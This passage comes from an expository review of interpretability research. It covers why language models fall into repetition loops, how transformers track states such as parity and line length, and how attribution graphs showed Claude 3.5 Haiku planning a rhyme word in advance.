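Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, the loop continues if each token of the phrase beats its strongest rival. A token with a probability of only 30 per cent can do this if the remaining probability is spread thinly enough. Under plain sampling, the chance of completing one more copy of a phrase with L tokens is a product:

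chance of one more copy = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(L)

Here q(1) is the probability of the phrase's first token given the text so far, q(2) is the probability of the second, and so on. The probability of ten more copies is the product of the probabilities of all ten.

Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. If the next token of the phrase has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only token kept, so the model cannot leave the loop at that point. The table gives invented figures for a five-token phrase in which every token has the same probability.

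| Probability of each token | One more copy, plain sampling | Ten more copies, plain sampling | Greedy decoding | Top-p with threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | loop continues | escape possible |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | loop continues | loop continues |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | loop continues | loop continues |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% | loop continues | loop continues |

In Chen and Wang's tests with a threshold of 0.9, the model could not stop repeating between 71 and 100 per cent of the phrases during the last ten repetitions. Under plain sampling, it was always possible for the model to stop.

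The probabilities rise as the loop goes on, so a loop that continues past its first few copies becomes harder to leave. Chen and Wang prove that even plain sampling has a nonzero probability of leaving a model in a loop forever if the chances of escape at each copy add up to a finite total. The loop is certain to end eventually if the chance of escape at the nth copy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because the total is then infinite, but it may never end if the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

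### The same loop from different mechanisms

These calculations hold regardless of what makes the probabilities high, so they don't show that induction heads are responsible. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that induction heads drive repetition by dominating the logits, but Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025.

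Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether repetition has a single mechanism. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It ended up repeating itself in 82 per cent of cases. For each phrase the model repeated, they built a second prompt of that phrase written twice. The model produced the same repeated text after ordinary writing and after an explicit pattern to copy.

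The probabilities rose in both settings, but they started high after ordinary writing and low after the explicit pattern. The high starting probabilities may be partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only sentences that had led to loops. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, promoted the repeated token in both settings. After ordinary writing, their contribution did not jump until the text contained two copies of the phrase. Before that, many heads each contributed a little. After the explicit pattern, a few heads pushed towards repetition while others pushed increasingly against it.

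Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than induction produces the first repeats, which then trigger copying. This fits the induction account of how loops persist, but it means that induction would explain little about how they begin. The evidence is indirect because they estimated which token each head's output favoured and did not ablate the heads.

MLP layers also contribute to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons in these layers that become more active once a text starts repeating. For each of four models, they collected 1,000 looping texts and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repeated phrase's second appearance with its average over the 30 tokens from that point on. The neurons with the largest increases were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

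The researchers then switched these neurons off from the start of repetition in 100 new looping texts per model. This reduced the number that looped by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, while switching off random neurons had less effect. The researchers estimated that about 70 per cent of the problem remained unexplained. Switching the neurons on made more ordinary texts loop, but so did switching on random neurons, to a lesser extent. In one example from Gemma-2B, the model finished its current sentence about kitchen sinks before it began copying earlier sentences. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than any particular next token.

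If induction heads detected the pattern and passed it to repetition neurons, we might expect the neurons to be in the same layers as the heads or slightly later ones. In Gemma-2B, both were concentrated in two of the same regions, though induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, their locations did not match well. Layer counts are weak evidence for or against this explanation, since heads can influence neurons many layers later.

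The effect of removing induction heads on repetition is hard to interpret because the heads do so much else. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave LLaMA-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise patterns such as XHXH. Removing three or more of its 1,024 heads, chosen for their induction scores, cut its success at recognising the letter patterns by about 75 per cent, and its output often broke down. A model this damaged might loop less even if induction heads did not cause its loops. Removing repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with much less harm, while removing those in the last layers severely harmed pattern recognition.

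### When reasoning models go in circles

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can also repeat ideas before they repeat words. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Among models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 per cent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, on about 5 per cent. Loops that repeated digits were common in every kind of open model, while loops that repeated statements occurred mostly in reasoning models.

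To track ideas rather than words, Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors within each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the loops of statements they examined, the model began cycling through the same clusters before it began repeating itself verbatim. Sentences starting with words like "But" or "Wait" became more frequent just before the loop, often when the model could not solve the problem but kept trying.

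Once the words repeated exactly, most of the model's attention went to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, which by then were copies. Duan and colleagues think this attention pattern keeps the loop going. Their explanation is compatible with induction heads, but heads that match only exact tokens cannot account for the earlier stage, when the sentences still differ. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads also match similar tokens, which might extend copying to paraphrases, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

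They tested whether the early stage predicts the later one. A detector using the sentence vectors caught 64 to 76 per cent of coming loops, depending on the model, with an average warning of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of texts that never looped. So if the detector does measure circling thoughts, models often recover from them.

Looping may also originate in training. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a stronger model's output often loop even when the stronger model rarely does. They attribute this to errors in learning, meaning that the student model has not matched the distribution it was trained on. In a synthetic graph path-finding task, transformers also tended to repeat the same mistakes, so a few actions kept recurring. Sampling at a higher temperature, which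 makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, reduced looping but did not correct the learning errors, and the reasoning remained much longer than necessary.

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models tend to loop less, but Duan and colleagues reported no clear relation with size. The LoopBench figures partly fit both findings. Among the models DeepSeek trained from Qwen, the looping rate fell from 62 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 50 per cent at 32 billion, but among the Qwen3 models it stayed near 30 per cent.

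### Training data or weights

Researchers also disagree about whether looping comes mainly from repetition in the training text or from the trained network. The best evidence for the role of data comes from experiments by Li and colleagues, which Vera Zúñiga recounts in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026). Li's group trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were and found that repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the output. Hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training reduced repetition in the output.

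Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models. He gave each one two random tokens, took its most probable next token, then repeatedly fed back only the latest two tokens. He counted how many of 96 starts ended with the model predicting the same token over and over. The share was 43 per cent for Pythia-160M and 5 per cent for GPT-Neo-125M, even though both are transformers of similar size trained on the same collection of text, the Pile.

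Larger versions of the two models differed in the same way, yet both often reached the same token, a line break. GPT-Neo-1.3B reached it from more than half of the starts but never stayed there. The data these models shared may have influenced where the sequence went, while something else determined whether it stayed there. That could be the tokenizer, the order of the data or many other training choices.

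This result is weak evidence about ordinary loops. An induction head has almost nothing to match when the window holds only two tokens, and the effect disappeared in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens. The result also comes from comparing finished models, so it cannot overturn an experiment that changed the training data. It does show that models of similar size trained on the same text can differ in their tendency to repeat.

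Research on how induction heads form makes the two explanations seem more compatible. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* found that their formation depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text from the Pile, but ignored one model's errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. That model's training text still contained all the repetition, but training did not reward the model for copying.

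Only one of the 128 heads in Sahin and colleagues' model scored above 80 per cent for attending to the right earlier token, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Their model was also 66 per cent less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences. Repetition in the data therefore seems to matter largely because predicting it lowers the training error, so the model learns to copy. Sahin and colleagues measured copying rather than spontaneous loops, so it is still an inference that this learned copying leads to looping. Their model also learned tasks whose answers were not in the text, such as naming a country's capital, which counts against Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis that induction heads underlie most learning from context.

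### How loops start and end

The clearest evidence that starting a loop differs from continuing one comes from Google's Gemma 4 models. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) prompted these models for long factual lists. The smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 entries right when listing the 88 constellations, then wrote "Volans" for all the rest while continuing the numbering.

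The researchers removed each layer's output in turn and measured how much the probability of the next loop token changed. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect, but the edit that best prevented loops was in earlier layers. It reversed the sign of one neuron in layer 10 and amplified another in layer 12. The researchers found this edit only by having altered models generate complete answers. The single-token test had located where the model wrote the repeated token, rather than the best place to stop it from entering the loop.

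Across four Gemma models, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 out of 384 on new prompts and random seeds. But for one model, and for E2B with reasoning switched on, they did not clearly outperform random edits of the same kind. Neuron rankings also changed between loops. In E4B, two loops from the same prompt shared on average fewer than 10 of their top 100 neurons. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that they have not found a universal loop circuit.

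Whether a loop ends depends partly on the program that draws the tokens. Under top-p sampling, the model cannot leave a loop once the probability of the repeated token reaches a threshold. Chen and Wang show that subtracting 3 from the logit of each repeated token raises this threshold only from 0.9 to 0.9945, which some loops exceed. A penalty that grows with each copy can guarantee an exit if it eventually outweighs the model's preference for the loop over unused tokens. However, strong penalties also suppress legitimate repetition. In a test by Lazaridis and colleagues, one led the E4B model to invent commands in the Rust programming language because it had already used the real ones.

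Models can also fail to sustain a loop. When asked to repeat a single word, they often drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to long repetition, which disrupts a circuit that normally directs a large share of attention to the first token.

When a model repeats text exactly, induction heads explain well, though incompletely, why the next token is likely. Because a loop determines its own future text, they also help explain why a particular rollout stays in one. They do not explain why the rollout entered the loop, or why it settled on "Volans" rather than another constellation, because an induction head will copy whatever the text already contains. How often a model loops is a property of its distribution of rollouts, and the edits to Gemma provide evidence about this because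 Lazaridis and colleagues counted loops in complete answers.

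## Keeping track of a running state: iteration heads and line-length counting

A repetition loop is fairly easy to explain because little changes between rounds except the number of copies. Many other tasks require state tracking, in which the model keeps updating something such as a running total, the positions of chess pieces or the number of characters on a line. In one well-understood circuit for state tracking, the model writes the state into the text after every step and reads it back. In another, the model computes the state internally at each token without writing it down.

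### A circuit that reads its own last answer

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers on tasks of the form

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, s(t) is the state after that step, and F is a fixed rule. In the parity task, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the state is 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged and an input of 1 flips it. The model reads all the inputs and an end marker, then writes s(1), s(2) and so on, one token per step, as a very simple chain of thought.

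To write the next state, the network needs the previous state and the next input. The previous state is the last token in the text, so it is already in the residual stream at the current position. The next input is harder to find, because how far back it lies depends on the length of the input. A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do it as follows:

1. The head in layer 1 attends to the end marker and copies its position.
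2. The MLP in layer 1 uses this and the current position to work out which input comes next.
3. The head in layer 2 attends to that input and copies it.
4. The MLP in layer 2 applies F to the previous state and the input, which gives the next token.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, although it uses two heads. It finds its target by position, rather than by matching tokens as an induction head does.

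For example, suppose the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 are at positions 1 to 4, with the end marker at position 5. The end marker also stands for the starting state, 0.

| Step | Current position | Token there | Position to read | Input found | Previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | end marker | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
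| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 1, which is right because three 1s is an odd number. The circuit has no internal loop. The model repeated the same computation four times, with the same weights, by generating one token after another.

Storing the state in the text also makes the process fragile. Suppose the program draws 0 instead of 1 at step 2. The circuit then flips 0 to 1 at step 3 and 1 to 0 at step 4, as it should, so the final answer is wrong. Someone who examined only the last token would find the circuit working correctly.

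### What the small models learned

The main experiments used a residual stream of 128 numbers and sequences of up to 32 inputs. Besides parity, the tasks were copying a string of 0s and 1s and a harder task that Cabannes and colleagues call polynomial iteration. In polynomial iteration, the model multiplies the state by the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11.

In models trained on copying or parity, the attention patterns matched the proposed circuit and barely changed with the input values. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers forced the heads to follow the ideal pattern and blocked all other attention, but fell almost to chance when they blocked attention to the end marker or to the next input. These results are strong evidence for the circuit, partly because there were only two heads to explain.

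If attention only fetches the information and the MLP applies the rule, a model should be able to learn a new rule without relearning its attention pattern. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model on copying, then retrained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). In another experiment, with up to 16 inputs, models trained on polynomial iteration for 200 epochs and then on parity solved parity in under 300 epochs total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained only on parity. The researchers suggest that code and mathematics in training data may improve large models' reasoning in a similar way, but they tested this only on their small tasks.

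Training did not always produce an iteration head. When the vectors were small, the network had difficulty subtracting positions. In some models, the second head attended only to every other input because the first layer had already combined neighbouring inputs. A three-layer model with two heads per layer split the computation across several heads. Even a one-layer transformer learned to write correct parity steps, so it must have used a different circuit.

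### What one forward pass can compute

A network can compute parity without written steps by adding up all the inputs at once and checking whether the total is odd. Cabannes and colleagues found that answering directly worked better for some of the smaller models. Written steps matter more when the order of the inputs is important and there is no such shortcut.

The theory behind this uses "circuit" in a different sense, to mean a network of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Gates in these circuits can test whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. Circuits for the class NC1 have simpler gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.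 Adding up many numbers is in TC0. Tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC1, so it is outside TC0 unless the two classes are the same. Researchers widely believe they are different.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and earlier work had shown that it can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. This assumes that its internal numbers have at most about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much written steps add to the problems a transformer can solve in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

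| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof for about n steps uses nearly the same procedure as an iteration head. The last token holds the machine's state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and a feed-forward layer looks up the new state. The positive results assume idealised attention, which averages equally over the best matches, and a slightly modified normalisation step. The limits hold without these assumptions.

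Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no model with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only polynomially can answer such problems directly at every length. But for expressions of any given length, some model with five layers, five heads per layer and a fixed width can write out the full working. Feng and colleagues attribute this to greater effective depth, because each written token returns a result from the top of the network to the bottom. A two-layer model that writes 32 states can therefore carry out a chain of computation 64 layers deep.

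*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if precision stays constant as the input grows, one pass is confined to AC0, a class smaller than TC0 that does not include parity. With T written steps, such a model can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

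These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not rule out a 12-layer model that handles a hundred rearrangements in one pass. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### Sixty states instead of two

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 on one of the hard problems to see what solution it would actually learn. The problem used a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects. The model read a list of these rearrangements and wrote the resulting order after each one, so there were 60 possible states.

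As in the iteration head, attention brought the next input to the position of the last written state. Activation patching showed that MLP layers did most of the remaining computation, especially the last one, which supplied 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's logit. The researchers could match 90 per cent of the neurons in that layer to particular resulting states. A neuron matched to a state became active for the combinations of previous state and input that lead to that state, so the layer worked much like a lookup table for F.

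Zhang and colleagues then put errors into the written states. Errors in earlier states had almost no effect, but when the latest state was wrong, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7 per cent. This is expected if the model takes its state from the last token, because applying the same rearrangement to two different orders always gives two different results. A network that recalculated everything from the original inputs would have been unaffected.

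After training on texts with such errors, the model gave the right next state 89.6 per cent of the time. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from internal vectors, suggested that the true previous state was still available inside the network. Zhang and colleagues think the model had learned to retrieve that state from its computations at earlier positions. If so, training had shifted part of the state tracking from the written text to the key-value cache.

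They describe the learned algorithm as robust, but its accuracy fell quickly on inputs longer than those used in training. After training on up to 20 inputs, the model got 98 per cent of sequences right at 21 inputs, 53 per cent at 23, 9 per cent at 25 and none at 30. A recurrent network, which passes an internal state from step to step, scored 100 per cent at all of these lengths. Feng and colleagues reported good results on longer inputs for their own tasks, so this weakness may depend on the task or the training. But a circuit can carry out each step correctly at familiar lengths without implementing a general algorithm.

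### Counting the characters on a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a text has to determine after each word whether the next one will fit. This is hard because the tokens do not come with their lengths and the text does not state the width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

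In the main example of line-length counting, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line is 42 characters long after the word "called". The likely continuation is "aluminum" followed by a full stop, which takes ten characters including the space before it. Only eight are left, so the model gives a new line a probability of 0.79. An attribution graph, which maps the features that influenced this prediction, showed the main steps. The model estimates the current line's length and the maximum line width, compares the two to estimate how many characters remain, and then compares that number with the length of the likely next word.

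Several attention heads in the first layer estimate how many characters the current line has used. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. If a head shifts after four tokens, and a token averages about four characters, its output indicates a count of about 16 while it attends to the line break and a higher count afterwards. Each head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads shift at different points, so the sum of their outputs is much more precise than the output of any one head. The five main heads in the first layer accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads across the first two layers accounted for 97 per cent.

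### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. They call this curve a manifold, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variation. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping ranges, with about two active at a time.

A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct without using very long vectors for the high ones. It also helps an attention head compare the count with the width. The head compares a query with a key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, the result would grow with both instead of peaking when they were close.

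A simplified version with a circle shows how a curve solves this. Place each count i at an angle of 2i degrees and each width k at 2k degrees, then let the head rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees. The match score is

score = cos(2k − 2i − 10 degrees)

Whatever the line width, the score is highest when five characters remain (k − i = 5). In the example above, with k = 50 and i = 42, the score is cos(6 degrees), or 0.99. After only ten characters, it would be cos(70 degrees), or 0.34.

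Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do something similar on the real curve. They rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes them attend strongly to the previous line break near the end of a line. One of these heads gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, so together they distinguish the two cases.

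For the final decision of whether to break the line, the network represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it does not. When applied to real text, a plane calculated from average vectors ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not 91 per cent of the time.

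### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Removing the six-dimensional count from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they replaced the vector for 42 characters with the average vector for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, as did a similar edit to the representation of the characters remaining.

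They also used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. In files that record code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks a place to start counting from. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones were largely symbols from code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away. This is better evidence than another ablation would have been, because the researchers predicted the error from the heads' behaviour on other texts.

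Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, how it handles uncertainty about the count, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens. They relied on features to account for the choice of the next word and did not explain that computation in the same detail.

A later paper, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, studies when such a circuit appears by tracking a small transformer as it trains on text with a fixed line width. The counting curve emerged abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count before then had no effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tests openly available models on the same task and finds that size alone does not determine how well they do.

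### Two ways to keep a state

An iteration head computes each state from the previous one. The line-counting heads instead mostly recompute the count at every token, by attending back to the last line break and estimating the distance. One pass is enough for this because a network can add up lengths in parallel.

Errors therefore affect the two circuits differently. A wrong parity state changes every later state, unless a second error cancels it. A poor estimate of the character count at one token need not affect the next, because the heads estimate the count again. During generation, though, the model counts from the line breaks it writes, so if it misplaces one, the next line's count starts from the misplaced break.

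### Larger models

Two studies found no evidence that larger networks follow a changing state step by step across their layers, although this is possible in principle. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to predict the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements, without feeding the intermediate orders back in as text. Their evidence fits a method that combines rearrangements in groups. Given eight rearrangements, one layer combines neighbouring pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and a third combines the two fours. A hundred rearrangements need only seven such rounds, so a model with 12 layers can handle them.

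Some models also used a shortcut. They first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used grouping to identify the correct one among those left. These models generally did worse on long sequences. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned, so models can learn different circuits even for the same precisely defined task.

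In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used ordinary language and larger models that they had not trained for the task. Their texts describe objects in seven boxes, then add, remove or move some of them, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If CodeLlama-13B kept track of every box as it read, its state at the end should show where every object was. Probes located fewer than 30 per cent of the mentioned objects, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. But probes for whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

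Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only once the text specifies which box the question is about. They found no sign that it then applied the changes one after another across its layers, and Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. Linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but the circuit for adding objects also supports this conclusion. Its heads link each object to a box at the point where the text mentions the object, and later heads retrieve the object at the end of the text.

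This method is fragile when objects are removed. The models mark a removed object with a tag that lowers its score everywhere, instead of deleting it from one box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. They suspect that a model has less need to maintain a full state when the text names the objects.

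The larger models resemble the line counter more than the iteration head in that they look back over the text when they need an answer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) argues that many tasks with real source code require more state tracking than current models can express or have learned. Models can get around limits on a single pass by writing out intermediate states, so their chains of thought are the obvious place to look for iteration heads in large models, but none of these studies looked there.

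### Why these explanations reach so far

Researchers could explain these circuits in such detail partly because the same step repeats. Once they understood how a model writes one parity state or decides on one line break, the same explanation applied to the next. The states also have few possible values (two for parity, 60 for the rearrangements and about 150 for the line counter), so researchers could examine every one. Because they knew the task, they could also calculate the right state at each token and check whether the network contained it.

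Knowing the task was not always enough to find the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the line-breaking mechanism using only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent separately. They learned what to look for from features extracted from the model. Long natural reasoning is even harder to explain, since its steps differ and nobody has a list of its possible states.

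The line-breaking study explains why a token was likely given the text so far, which is the first of the three questions. Its tests used existing text, and its account takes the words on the line largely as given, so it does not explain why a particular rollout has the lines it does. An iteration head explains more of a rollout because, for a given input, a well-trained model gives almost all the probability to one token at each step. Explaining each step therefore comes close to explaining the whole rollout and the distribution of rollouts. If each of 32 states has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, about 97 per cent of rollouts will contain no errors. For the other 3 per cent, the circuit explains how an error spreads through the later states, but the first wrong token may just have been an unlucky draw.

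## Planning a rhyme: attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can work out where to break a line from the text so far, but to end a line with a rhyme it needs a word it has not written yet, and the preceding words must lead up to that word. It could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, sometimes chooses the last word first. They based this finding on attribution graphs like the one for line-breaking.

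### Replacing neurons with features

An MLP layer is made up of neurons, units that each output one number. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders, separate networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it copies, but only a few are active at a time. These units are the features in an attribution graph, and researchers label them based on the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

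Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out the method, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

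ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) × a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) × a(ℓ)

The transcoder learns the weight matrices W_enc and W_dec. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between the real and reconstructed outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the copy's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they therefore correct the copy by adding an error term at each layer and position that cancels the transcoder's error. They also fix the attention patterns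 and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but it could do so through a different mechanism, so a graph is a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the model itself.

### One graph for one token

The graph has nodes for input tokens, features, error terms and output logits. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the direct influence of one node on another is linear:

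A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source node s on this prompt, and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to the target node t. Between two features, the strength is

w(s → t) = sum over layers ℓ of dec(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) · enc(t)

The vector dec(s, ℓ) is what s adds at layer ℓ for each unit of activation, and enc(t) is the direction that t reads. J(ℓ) is the linear map that carries a vector from the position of s to the position and layer of t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that input exceeds the threshold.

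The table shows a tiny graph for the word "rabbit" at the end of a line, with invented nodes and numbers.

| Source | Target | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rhymes with "it", at the end of line 1 | planned word "rabbit", at the line break | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| planned word "rabbit", at the line break | say "rabbit", near the end of line 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| hungry animal, near the end of line 2 | say "rabbit", near the end of line 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
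| error term | say "rabbit", near the end of line 2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| say "rabbit", near the end of line 2 | logit of "rabbit" | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The three edges into the say-"rabbit" feature add up to 2.5. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, it becomes active and adds 5.0 to the logit. The planned word supplies 72 per cent of the feature's input, so 3.6 of that 5.0 traces back to the line break. But suppressing the planned word would remove the entire 5.0, because the remaining input of 0.7 is below the threshold. Edges describe one run of the model and do not reliably predict the effect of a large intervention.

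Attribution graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

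Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model, choosing the most probable token at each step, continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the attribution graph for "rabbit" to show improvisation, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line.

The researchers found that important parts of the graph were at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn activated features at the end of the second line that promoted "rabbit". Suppressing the features at the line break, or adding features for other words and rhymes, strongly changed the probabilities for the last word.

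The researchers also varied the position of the edit. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem, editing one token position at a time. Only the edit at the line break affected the last word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere is a weak test. Adding "green" is a better test because it could have had an effect at any position.

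A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the model rewrote the entire second line 500 times under each intervention, it changed the structure of the line to reach the new ending.

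To test whether this worked more widely, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" and "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green," which does not rhyme. The 70 per cent therefore measures how well a feature at the line break can control an ending, and is weak evidence of how often the model plans an ending by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features or the model may not have planned.

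### How far the explanation reaches

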